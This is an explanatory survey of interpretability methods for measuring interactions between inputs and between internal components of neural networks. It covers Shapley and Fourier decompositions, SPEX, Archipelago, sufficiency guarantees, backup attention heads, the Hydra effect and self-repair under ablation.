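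An additive model can't represent XOR, which fails the four-corner test. Many additive models pass the sum through a final curve that turns log-odds into probabilities, which lets them approximate AND closely. For example, log-odds of −30 + 20x + 20y give probabilities very near 0, 0, 0 and 1 at the four corners. The curve isn't enough for XOR, because no strictly increasing rescaling makes XOR additive.

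If the four cases of XOR are equally common, the additive model with the smallest average squared error predicts ½ every time, so anyone who checks its predictions will see that something is wrong. But a network that computes XOR perfectly makes no errors, and its Shapley values of 0 and 0 at (1,1) sum exactly to the output.

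## Can a non-additive function still be broken down exactly?

A function of two on/off inputs has three outputs besides the baseline, which is set to 0, but Shapley values describe it with only two numbers. Adding a third number for the pair is enough to recover all three outputs. For any number of inputs, one number for each group of inputs reproduces every output exactly, however far the function is from additive.

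### One term for each group

Let v(S) be the output when only the parts in the set S are present, with v(∅) = 0. The term for a single part is its output alone, so a(1) = v(1). The term for a pair is the pair's output minus the two single terms, so a(12) = v(12) − v(1) − v(2), which is the four-corner calculation again. The term for three parts is v(123) minus the three single terms and the three pair terms.

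Carrying on like this gives every group a term, and v(S) is the sum of the terms for all the groups inside S. The sum can't fail, because the definition makes each new term equal to whatever the smaller groups leave over. Written directly in terms of the outputs, the rule is

a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T),

where the sum runs over every set T inside S, and |S| is the number of parts in S. For three parts, this gives v(123) − v(12) − v(13) − v(23) + v(1) + v(2) + v(3).

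| Term | AND | OR | Average | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a(1) | 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| a(2) | 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| a(12) | 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

These are the coefficients in the formulas xy, x + y − xy, ½x + ½y and x + y − 2xy. The pair term for OR is negative because the second input adds nothing once the first is 1. For XOR it is −2 because it has to cancel both single terms when both inputs are 1.

A pair can interact even if its term is 0. For x AND y AND z, the only non-zero term is a(123) = 1. By the definition that Tsang and colleagues use, x and y interact because the effect of x depends on y when z is on. The term a(12) is 0 because it compares only outputs with z off, which are all 0.

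Shapley values follow from these terms in one step. As parts arrive one at a time, a(S) enters the total only when the last member of S arrives. Over all possible orders, each member is last equally often, so each gets an equal share:

φᵢ = Σ a(S)/|S|,

where the sum runs over every group S that contains i. For XOR, each input gets 1 + (−2)/2 = 0, so its zero comes from two effects that cancel, not from a lack of effects.

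The same sharing can give two negative words positive scores. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress", in which methods that score each word separately assign positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails". Suppose the sentiment score is 0 without these two words, −1 with either of them and +1 with both. Then the interaction term a(12) is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and each word's Shapley value is −1 + 3/2 = ½. The double negative is visible in the three terms −1, −1 and 3, but not in the Shapley values.

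### What makes a decomposition short?

The number of possible terms doubles with each new part, so twenty parts give just over a million. An exact decomposition is therefore useful only if it is sparse, meaning that nearly all its terms are zero or close to zero.

Whether a function is sparse depends on how one writes it. The parity function returns 1 when an odd number of its inputs are on, so XOR is parity with two inputs. In the decomposition above, parity's term for each non-empty group S of inputs is (−2)^(|S|−1), which is never zero. Parity with ten inputs therefore needs 1,023 terms, one of them equal to −512, although its output is always 0 or 1.

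The Fourier decomposition handles parity much better. Its term for a group T depends on whether an even or odd number of T's members are present, not on whether they are all present:

v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| F(T),

where the sum runs over all groups T, including the empty one, and |S∩T| is the number of T's members in S. The term adds F(T) when that number is even and subtracts it when it is odd. Parity then has a constant of ½ and a single other term, −½, for the group of all its inputs.

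AND has the opposite problem. With ten inputs, it has one term in the first decomposition and 1,024 in the Fourier one, each of size 1/1,024. OR with ten inputs needs 1,023 terms in the first decomposition if the baseline is all inputs off, but only one if the baseline is all inputs on and the analyst switches them off, because the output changes only when all ten are off. So how sparse a network's interactions appear depends partly on the choice of basis and baseline.

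For the four functions of two inputs, the Fourier terms are:

| Term | AND | OR | Average | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F(∅) | ¼ | ¾ | ½ | ½ |
| F(1) | −¼ | −¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| F(2) | −¼ | −¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| F(12) | ¼ | −¼ | 0 | −½ |

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for Shapley values that uses only the Fourier terms for odd-sized groups of inputs. With two inputs, those are the middle two rows, which are identical for AND, OR and the average. So Shapley values leave out exactly the terms that distinguish these functions. More generally, for parity over any even number of inputs, every input has a Shapley value of 0.

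The Fourier terms are also easier to estimate. Calculating a(S) for a set of ten parts means adding and subtracting 1,024 outputs. If the outputs have independent random errors of the same size, the error in a(S) is 32 times as large. A Fourier term is an average, so its error is smaller than that of a single output. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm that searched for the a(S) terms failed in practice because it amplified noise in this way. They search for Fourier terms instead and convert them afterwards.

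### Stopping at pairs

Most interaction indices save effort by leaving out groups above some size, such as two, but they differ in how they handle the larger terms. The Shapley interaction index averages the four-corner calculation for a pair over different sets of other parts. The Shapley–Taylor index keeps the exact terms for single inputs and divides each larger term equally among the pairs inside it. Faith-Shap (Tsai et al., 2023) finds the formula with single and pair terms that best fits all the outputs, using a weighting like the one that turns LIME's coefficients into Shapley values.

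For x AND y AND z, whose only exact term belongs to all three inputs, they give:

| Index | Each input | Each pair | Sum of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | ⅓ | ½ | 2½ |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | ⅓ | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −⅙ | ½ | 1 |

The −⅙ in the last row is there because it improves the overall fit, not because each input lowers the output by itself. Faith-Shap's formula returns −⅙ with one input on and ⅙ with two on, though the true output is 0 in both cases. The Shapley–Taylor formula is right with one input on but returns ⅓ with two, so its total squared error is twice as large. Moving from single inputs to pairs therefore only moves the problem with Shapley values to larger groups of inputs. An index that stops at pairs still has to divide up the joint effects of three or more inputs, and its numbers don't show how much it has divided up.

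An interaction term is also easy to misread as a group's combined effect. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang et al.) discusses a negative review containing "bad" and "awful". Suppose each word alone gives a score of −2 and the two together give −3. The pair's interaction term is then +1, because the words partly repeat each other, and a display of interactions might colour the pair as positive. The paper's method, Archipelago, reports the combined effect, −3. Both numbers are correct, but −3 is more useful for someone who wants to know how the words affect the review's score.

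### Finding groups without trying them all

An analyst who can see a network's weights may not need to test groups of inputs. Interacting inputs must feed into a common unit, so Tsang and colleagues (2017) look for inputs with large weights into the same unit of the first hidden layer. They train the network with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. They can also add a small separate network for each input to model its individual effect, which the main network might otherwise represent through spurious interactions.

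The method then scores a group of inputs at each unit by taking an average of the absolute values of the group's incoming weights and multiplying it by a measure of how strongly the unit can affect the output. The average must be zero if any weight is zero, which rules out the ordinary mean. To avoid testing every group, it considers only the two inputs with the largest weights at each unit, then the three largest, and so on.

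These scores ignore the biases, so they can count interactions that don't occur. In the XOR network, both hidden units have the same incoming weights, so the method gives each unit a positive score for the pair of inputs, although only the AND unit creates an interaction.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks*, use the weights differently. They add a network's connections from strongest to weakest and note when a group of inputs first becomes connected to the output, and when another input joins the group. The longer the interval between the two, the higher they rank the group. This method also measures connections, so it too doesn't account for biases.

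Archipelago needs only the model's outputs. For every pair of inputs, it performs the four-corner calculation twice, once with all the other inputs present and once with them all absent. For 100 inputs, this takes about 10,000 model runs, since many pairs share runs. It then merges interacting pairs that share an input, so if x interacts with y and y with z, it reports the group xyz.

Because of merging, Archipelago would report all three inputs of xy + yz + xz as one group, even though the function has no three-way interaction. Archipelago can also miss interactions that appear only when some of the other inputs are present and some absent. Suppose the output is 1 only when x and y are on and w and u are off. Archipelago would find the pairs xy and wu but not the interaction among all four inputs. Tsang and colleagues assume that such mixed cases don't occur among more than three inputs,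 arguing that a blank token has no meaning to combine with other words. This is plausible for blanks, but less so for baselines that have their own meaning, such as a black patch in an image.

### How SPEX finds large terms

Kang and colleagues designed SPEX to find interactions among hundreds of words without choosing in advance which groups to test. A set of 100 words contains about 75 million groups of five. According to Butler and colleagues, SPEX needs roughly 20,000 runs of the model to find interactions of that size.

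It relies on how Fourier terms change sign. Suppose the pair of words 3 and 7 has a large term. Masking or restoring either word alone reverses the term's sign. Changing both words together leaves the sign the same, and so does changing word 5. An analyst who could isolate the term could therefore identify its words by checking which changes reverse its sign.

To isolate the terms, Kang and colleagues choose masks in a pattern that sorts all the Fourier terms into 256 bins and gives the total for each bin. If only a few terms are large, many bins will contain just one large term. The researchers then repeat the runs with particular sets of words changed. They choose these sets using an error-correcting code from digital communications, so that a modest number of changes can identify the term's group of words even if a few of the signs are wrong. After finding a term, they subtract it from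 the other bins, which may reveal more terms.

Butler and colleagues cut the number of model runs by a factor of about ten. They run the model on randomly masked inputs and train a set of decision trees to predict its output from the mask. They then calculate the trees' Fourier terms exactly and keep the largest. This works well if a group of inputs with a large term usually contains smaller groups that also have large terms, because a decision tree builds up a group one input at a time.

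That condition resembles an old rule in statistics. In their survey, Tsang and colleagues trace the rule to Hamada and Wu, who held in 1992 that an interaction matters only if at least one of its variables also matters on its own. XOR breaks this rule in the Fourier decomposition, because its pair term is −½ and both single terms are 0. Butler and colleagues confirm with artificial functions that their method does badly when large groups don't come with smaller ones.

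### How many interactions do real models have?

The tasks included judging the sentiment of film reviews, answering questions about passages of text, and matching images with captions. For each task, the researchers fitted a short formula to the model's outputs and tested how well it predicted the outputs for new random masks.

About 200 Fourier terms predicted the model's output as well as a much longer formula did, both for film reviews of 256 to 512 words and for captioned images with 60 to 85 words and image patches. Most of the terms Kang and colleagues found involved fewer than five inputs. Butler and colleagues took the largest terms for 20 samples from the sentiment and caption tasks and removed one input at a time from each term's group. More than 80% of the resulting smaller groups were also among the largest terms.

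Formulas with interactions were, on average, about 15% to 25% more accurate than the best additive formula. As the researchers added more runs, the additive formula stopped improving but the formulas with interactions did not, so the interactions were probably real. But the size of the gap suggests that single words account for most of what these formulas can predict. SHAP did much worse than an additive formula fitted directly to the outputs, and in some cases its predictions were worse than always guessing the average.

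This is good but limited evidence that a short formula can describe these models fairly well. Kang and colleagues also report that only about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per cent of the possible terms in their formulas are non-zero. This percentage means little, because a 400-word review has about 10¹²⁰ possible terms, and any formula that fits on a computer uses a negligible share of them.

The interactions are low-order partly because of the settings. Kang and colleagues set the error-correcting code to identify groups of up to about five members, so SPEX would usually miss larger ones. Butler and colleagues continued the measurements on the 20 samples until the formula explained more than 90% of the variation in the output. Any larger groups they missed can therefore account for less than 10% of the variation, but that share could still be made up of very many small terms.

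How well a formula describes the model also depends on the masks. A random mask of a 400-word review nearly always keeps between 170 and 230 words. A formula that fits such masks describes how the model responds to reviews with about half their words missing, and it might not describe the complete review as well. Butler and colleagues partly address this by starting from the full input and removing the words that are most influential according to each formula. Removing the top words from their method changed the output over 20% more than removing the top words from the additive formula.

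All this evidence comes from models that are small by the standards of 2026, the largest with about 8 billion weights. Kang and colleagues also tried SPEX on a commercial model, GPT-4o mini, but only as a case study. They changed the trolley problem, a familiar ethical puzzle, so that the trolley was heading away from the people on the track. The model gave the wrong answer 92% of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction among four words, "pulling", "lever" and the two uses of "trolley". This fits Kang and colleagues' suggestion that the model was following the original puzzle, though one example can't establish it.

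The parts can also be training images or attention heads. Butler and colleagues treated 50,000 training images as the parts, using 300,000 networks that other researchers had trained, each on a random half of the images. Near-duplicate images had negative interactions, like the inputs to OR, because the second one adds little. Another experiment used 96 attention heads from three layers of a language model. Interactions accounted for more of the variation in later layers than in earlier ones, especially interactions between heads in the same layer.

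### Are sparse interactions concepts?

In several papers since 2023, Quanshi Zhang's research group has gone further, arguing from sparsity that the few groups with large a(S) terms are symbolic concepts the network has learned. In an image of a cat, such a group might consist of the patches that show the ears, nose and fur.

They offer three kinds of support. The terms add up exactly to the network's output for every possible mask. Only a few terms are large, and in 2024 Qihan Ren, Zhang and others proved that this must happen under certain conditions. Similar groups also appear across different inputs and across different networks trained for the same task.

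The exact sum is not evidence that a network has learned concepts, because it holds for every function. Even a table of random numbers, which has learned nothing, can be decomposed this way.

The proof is more informative, but it depends on three conditions. Roughly, the network must have no interactions among very large groups, its confidence must rise on average as more of the input becomes visible, and hiding part of the input must not reduce that confidence too sharply. Parity violates the first two, which is why its decomposition isn't sparse. The conditions seem reasonable for a network that recognises cats, but less obviously so for one that checks a proof or runs a program, where a single missing symbol can change the result.

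Zhang's group has proposed splitting the output into a part made of ANDs and a part made of ORs, and looking for the split that leaves the fewest terms. Including ORs is sensible because a network may well respond to any one of several words. But when researchers choose a representation because it is sparse, its sparsity is weaker evidence about the network. They would need to show that the same search finds much less sparsity in comparable functions that contain no concepts.

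The group's best evidence is that the terms recur across inputs and networks, which shows that they capture regularities in behaviour and aren't accidents of one example. But the terms are calculated entirely from inputs and outputs, so any two networks that compute the same function have the same terms, whatever happens inside them. A single internal variable can also produce several terms. For example, the property "exactly one input is on" is one variable in the XOR network, but its decomposition has terms of 1, 1 and −2.

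Butler and colleagues make a more modest claim for their own method, and it fits the evidence better. They say that the method identifies which combinations of inputs matter, and that researchers can then use mechanistic interpretability to study how the model uses them.

### Guarantees when interactions are limited

A short list of interactions can also help to prove things about a model, for example that a set of inputs is sufficient. A set is sufficient if fixing its inputs keeps the prediction the same however the others vary within a given range. At (1,1), either input alone is sufficient for OR, but AND and XOR need both. Sufficiency therefore distinguishes AND from OR here, while Shapley values do not. The set of all inputs is always sufficient, so people usually want the smallest sufficient set.

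For a neural additive model, that set is easy to find. Suppose a model approves a loan if the applicant's score is at least 0, and this applicant scores 10. Suppose also that changing the four inputs could lower the score by at most 1, 2, 4 and 8 points. The first three can remove only 7 points together, so fixing the fourth is enough to guarantee approval. A program called a verifier can calculate the most each input could lower the score separately.

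This method doesn't work when inputs interact, because the harm one input can do then depends on the others. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies models that add up the outputs of small networks, each of which may receive several inputs. It proves that for some fixed limit on the number of inputs per network, finding the smallest sufficient set is as hard in the worst case as it is for an unrestricted neural network. Under standard assumptions, the number of verifier runs needed in that case grows exponentially. The theorem doesn't show that the problem is already hard with a limit of two.

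They give two ways around this. The first is to merge inputs that interact, directly or through other inputs, into groups. If the groups are small, the method for additive models works again, with groups in place of single inputs.

This requires a stricter kind of sparsity than SPEX relies on. The function x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + … + x₉₉x₁₀₀ has only 99 terms, each with two inputs, but they link all 100 inputs into a single group. A model can therefore have few interactions, each involving few inputs, and still not meet the condition.

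The second way is to use a test stricter than sufficiency. The method picks the worst values of the unfixed inputs separately for each small network, even if two networks then get different values for the same input. In one of Refaeli and colleagues' examples, two networks share an input that can be 0 or 1. One contributes −2 when the input is 0 and 3 when it is 1, and the other does the reverse. The true total is always 1, so the prediction is safe. But the separate worst cases add up to −4, so the method rejects the set. Any set that passes this test is sufficient, but the smallest one that passes may be larger than necessary.

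Refaeli and colleagues compared both methods with two greedy ones, which start with all the inputs fixed and release them one at a time. They used nine standard tabular datasets, on subjects such as credit and heart disease, and allowed only small changes to the inputs. With small separate groups, their method found the smallest sets on average for all nine datasets and was the fastest on seven. On one dataset of credit applications, it fixed 21% of the inputs, while the greedy methods fixed 55% and 62%. With the stricter test, it found the smallest sets on only four of the nine datasets.

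Models limited to small groups were at most about one percentage point less accurate than models that included every pair of inputs, and on some datasets they were slightly more accurate. On a bicycle-hire dataset, allowing interactions among four inputs instead of two raised accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0%. But the linked groups also grew, and the method could no longer solve every case.

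## Why do the effects of a network's units fail to add up?

The interactions in the last section depend only on a network's inputs and outputs. Researchers can also record every intermediate value inside a network. In the transformer, the most common kind of language model, many of those values do add up.

A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token of the text. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP, a block of simple units that works on one token at a time. Every head and MLP takes the current vector as input, computes a new vector of the same length and adds it to the current one. Following Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), researchers call this running total the residual stream. Its final value is the starting vector plus the outputs of all the components.

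To predict the next token, the model multiplies the final vector by a table of numbers called the unembedding matrix. This gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The final vector is the sum of the components' outputs, so, as notes from the Bau Lab explain, multiplying each output by the matrix and then adding the results gives the same logits. Direct logit attribution uses this to calculate each component's share of a logit, called its direct effect.

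### Where the sum stops being exact

Just before the unembedding, the model normalises the final vector by dividing it by a number proportional to its length. Suppose the residual stream contains only (3, 0) from a head and (0, 4) from an MLP. The total is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by the length gives (0.6, 0.8). If the logit is 10 times the sum of these two numbers, it is 14, with 6 from the head and 8 from the MLP.

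Removing the head leaves (0, 4), and dividing by its length of 4 gives (0, 1). The logit is now 10, so removing the head lowers it by 4, not by the head's share of 6. Removing the MLP instead also leaves a logit of 10, although the MLP's share was 8. The shares add up to 14 only because they are all calculated using the original length of 5.

Baroni and Schaeffer (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed the normalisation layers from every model in GPT-2, an older family of language models from OpenAI. The largest model's prediction loss rose by only 0.03. Without these layers, direct logit attribution gives the exact direct effect of each component. But removing them didn't significantly improve the accuracy of attribution patching, which quickly estimates the effect of replacing a component's activity. Normalisation is therefore probably not the main obstacle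 to that method's accuracy.

Attention is another source of non-additivity. For each earlier token, an attention head multiplies a "query" vector by a "key" vector to get a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head uses these to compute a weighted sum of the tokens' "value" vectors. The output therefore contains products of quantities from different earlier components. One component may determine which tokens get large weights and another what their value vectors contain, and neither has much effect without the other.

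Softmax can also hide a token's importance, because the weights must sum to 1. Suppose two tokens both have the value 1 and weights of 0.49, and a third has the value 0 and a weight of 0.02. The output is 0.98. If one of the first two weights drops to 0, the other rises to 0.96, so the output hardly changes. If both drop to 0, the output falls to 0. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this attention self-repair and proves that it can make the slope with respect to a token's score almost zero even when the token's weight matters. Methods that rank components by slopes can therefore miss important ones.

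### Two units with the same signal

Ablation measures a component's total effect, including its effects through later components. Direct logit attribution leaves out those indirect effects. The two measures can differ even in a network with only two relevant units, p and q.

In one version of the network, p and q each supply a signal of 1, and the output is 1 if at least one signal arrives. In a second version, p supplies 1, but q comes later and supplies 1 − p, and the output is p + q.

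| Removed | Shared signal: p, q → output | Takeover: p, q → output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| p | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| q | 1, 0 → 1 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| Both | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

In both versions, removing either unit changes the output by 0 and removing both changes it by 1. Recording only the output therefore can't distinguish the versions, which differ in what q does while p is present. In the shared-signal version, q is already active but adds nothing to the output, whereas in the takeover version q is inactive until p is removed.

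Both rules in the takeover version, q = 1 − p and output = p + q, are straight lines, with no threshold, product or normalisation. The ablation effects still don't add up, because removing p changes what q contributes and so changes how much is lost by removing q. Non-additive ablation effects therefore don't show that a network is nonlinear.

An experimenter can distinguish the two versions by freezing q at its original value and then removing p. The output stays at 1 if the signal is shared, because q was already supplying it, but falls to 0 if q would have taken over. Other sources of non-additivity have their own tests:

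| Source | How to recognise it |
|---|---|
| Threshold or gate | Weaken the component gradually. The output stays flat and then bends. |
| Multiplication in attention | Hold the attention weights at their original values. The interaction shrinks or disappears. |
| Normalisation | Hold the scale at its original value. The discrepancy disappears. |
| Redundancy | Remove the components together. The damage is much greater than the separate effects suggest, though neither changes when the other goes. |
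| Compensation | Record the later components. Their outputs change after the ablation, and freezing them prevents the recovery. |
| Unnatural internal states | Try several replacement values. The result depends on the one chosen. |

A network can have several of these at once. Many recent models also contain gates, which multiply one number by a nonlinear function of another, so a gradual bend doesn't always mean a threshold.

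### Backup heads

The best-known case of compensation comes from GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and stop after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, which is the name that appears only once, here Mary. Across 100,000 examples, its logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's.

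Three heads, which Wang and colleagues call name movers, attend to the right name and copy it to the output. The researchers ablated these heads by replacing their outputs with averages from sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name to choose but keeps most of the rest. The difference between the logits fell by only 5%, although the researchers had expected the model to do much worse.

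Other heads were now supplying the name. Wang and colleagues selected the eight with the largest direct effects after the ablation and called them backup name movers. Four of these closely resembled the name movers, two attended equally to both names, and the other two mostly favoured the repeated name.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on their own prompts in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the name movers lowered the difference between the logits from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

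When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but froze the backups at their original outputs, the difference between the logits fell by a further 0.57. The backups' response therefore helps keep the answer right. About 80% of the increase in the backups' importance remained when the researchers held the normalisation scale fixed, so normalisation can't be the main reason for it.

They also tested whether any comparable damage would bring out the same heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose 16 that matched the name movers in depth, in how much harm their removal did and in how much it changed the output. After each ablation, they ranked the remaining heads by how much their importance had increased. A documented backup outranked another head 94% of the time when the name movers were removed, but only 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance, when the matched sets were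 removed. This is strong evidence against the idea that the backups are a generic reaction to damage.

The result fits the idea that GPT-2 has a higher-level function, "supply the right name", that doesn't depend on particular heads, but there is also an ordinary mechanism. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, report that the backup heads start moving names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. They also move names in some ordinary text with no ablation. So the backups seem to have much the same ability as the name movers and respond to much the same signal, and they are backups only for this kind of sentence. Several heads could share a job like this whether or not the network has a variable that represents the job.

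Some of the compensation comes from weaker opposition rather than from replacements. GPT-2 also has two negative name movers, which lower the logit of the right name. Their effect weakens when the name movers are removed, which offsets part of the loss and makes the name movers look less important than they were. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) reproduced the conditional backup by ablating groups of heads, using 256 pairs of names in one sentence template. It ranked the interaction between the name movers and the negative heads first.

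Ablating more heads can even do less harm. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found that ablating all 144 heads lowered the difference between the logits by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit lowered it by about 4.7. Once those 26 are ablated, ablating the other 118 therefore raises the difference by about 1.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues trace part of the problem to the usual way of scoring a single head. An experimenter runs the model on one prompt and replaces the head's activity with its activity on a second prompt. They could equally run the second prompt and insert the head's activity from the first. The difference between the two scores is the interaction given by the four-corner calculation, with the head as one part and everything that bypasses it as the other. For backup heads this interaction is negative,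 so the usual score makes them look unimportant.

The gap also depends on the prompts. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two methods ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. For the indirect-object task in the larger GPT-2 medium, with unrelated names in the second prompt, the correlation was only 0.15. A large interaction can therefore reflect the experimenter's choice of prompts as much as the head itself.

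### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, which could teach the network to work without them. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Compensation therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

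"The Hydra Effect" used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport somebody plays. For each prompt, it ablated one layer at a time, replacing the layer's output with outputs from the same layer on 15 other prompts, and measured the direct effect of every later layer on the model's preferred answer. In its examples, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. The paper named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

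Late MLPs also responded, but differently. They normally lower the logit of the most likely token, and after an ablation they lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues call the lowering "erasure". If an attention layer adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the attention layer lowers the logit by only 0.3. The drop is small because the MLP was already cancelling most of the attention layer's contribution, not because another component replaced it.

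In earlier layers most of the compensation came from attention, but by layer 23 of 32 nearly all of it came from the MLPs. The compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where attention and the MLPs together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Erasure explains much of the recovery in the later layers, and it also operates in an undamaged network. McGrath and colleagues also found attention layers that grew in importance, which fits the self-repair that the name "Hydra effect" suggests. But they point out that a language model never undergoes this kind of ablation in normal use, so a dedicated repair system would waste parameters. They conjecture that parts of the network might sometimes break during training, which would reward robustness.

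### How much of it does ablation create?

Rushing and Nanda tested whether compensation is common in ordinary text. In their main experiment, they ablated each head of Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a million tokens from its training data. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on it. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

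They found self-repair across several families of models, especially in later layers, but it was incomplete and very uneven. When they removed a head, the network could compensate only a little on one token and overcompensate on the next, so that the prediction improved. They concluded that no single mechanism was likely to explain self-repair.

Some of the repair came from normalisation. Removing a head's output usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the model divides everything else by a smaller number. Rushing and Nanda show that the logit changes by

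(S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect),

where S and S′ are the scales before and after the ablation. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale has hidden more than a third of the head's contribution, and no other component has done anything different.

Normalisation offset an average of about 30% of a head's direct effect across many layers, a figure Rushing and Nanda treat as a rough indication. The offset also depended on what replaced the head's output. For one head in the smaller Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the normalisation scale moved in the direction that offset the removal 91% of the time when they substituted the head's output on unrelated text, 99% with its average output, and every time with zeros. Replacing a helpful head's output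 with zeros in the last attention layer could even raise the right token's logit, although only normalisation could still compensate.

This part of self-repair is close to an experimental artefact. The normalisation is real, but it applies the same operation to any vector, and the recovery depends partly on the values the experimenter inserts. Rushing and Nanda warn that ablations can put a model in internal states that no input would produce, and that many other cases of self-repair may have similarly mundane explanations.

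Erasure explained another part of the repair. In the final MLP layer, a small number of neurons did much of the repair, often because they had been lowering the right token's logit and now did so less. In Llama-7B, for example, the most helpful neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But these neurons varied between prompts, so it would be hard to call them a repair module. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

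Gong and colleagues found something similar when they tried to generalise. They used 12 sets of heads with several different roles to test whether the heads that become more important after an ablation are also the ones responsible for the repair. The relationship was positive in 11 sets, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12, so the indirect-object backups may be an unusually clear case.

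### Repair that was already there

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation. A normal ablation compares only two states, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on only when another is ablated from one that always responds in proportion to its input. They therefore changed a component's signal by degrees.

They asked four open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether simple statements were true. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for a little over half of the preference for the right answer. They set these neurons to their normal value (a dose, λ, of 1), to the midpoint between the values for the true and false statements (0), to the value for the opposite statement (−1), and to several values between and beyond these. At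 each dose, they measured how much a later neuron or similar small component contributed to the right answer.

Between doses of 1 and −1, most of the contributions lay close to a straight line,

contribution = a + γλ.

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope, γ, reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of those 68, which means they helped more, or hindered less, as the original signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 components counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the components' effects at doses halfway between those three, with a typical error of 9% of each component's range.

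The takeover network above follows the same kind of rule. Its q = 1 − p, so the slope is −1, and halving p from 1 raises q to ½. A component that looks dormant may therefore be at the point on its line where its contribution is zero. GPT-2's backup heads weren't fully dormant, since they already contributed 0.57. Gong and colleagues found that this contribution grew as more name movers disappeared. Ahmad and colleagues also tried their method on the indirect-object heads. Seven of the ten heads it could reach followed the rule, all as counterweights.

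This is good evidence that compensation can be a fixed response and need not involve detecting damage. It is weaker evidence that a single explanation covers all compensation. The experiments cover one main task, one position in the text, and components selected because their weights favour or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Three of the ten GPT-2 heads didn't fit. The straight line also stops fitting at doses well beyond −1, where the response levels off.

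Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than one would expect from Rushing and Nanda's figure. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because removing a head's contribution usually shortens the residual stream, while replacing a neuron's value with its value for the opposite statement doesn't necessarily do so.

Components also oppose each other when nobody intervenes. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what different layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens of normal text. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, so each layer partly cancelled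 the one before. Layers further apart showed no such pattern.

The cancellation depends on the earlier layer's output. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled that output in the next layer's input, the next layer's output opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer sometimes added something similar in its place, much as in the Hydra effect. They suggest that one layer adds several possible interpretations of a token and the next removes the wrong ones, though they haven't tested this directly.

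Their finding makes it less surprising that later layers compensate for an ablation, since many of them already counteract neighbouring layers. But it can't explain every case, because GPT-2, where Wang and colleagues first found the backup heads, was one of the two model families without the pattern.

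## Can better methods of analysis remove the interactions?

Heads and neurons are parts of a network's design, and the computation it learns need not divide into the same parts. If their effects don't add, the analyst may simply have chosen the wrong parts. The two masses on springs were an example, because the sum and difference of their positions follow simpler laws than the individual positions do.

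Suppose the AND unit, ReLU(a + b − 1), takes its inputs a and b from two earlier units, and each input can be anything from 0 to 1. The two units interact in their effect on the output. But the output depends only on the sum s = a + b, so if we treat s as the only part, there is no interaction. The output still has a threshold at s = 1, so raising s from 0 to 1 has no effect, while raising it from 1 to 2 adds 1 to the output.

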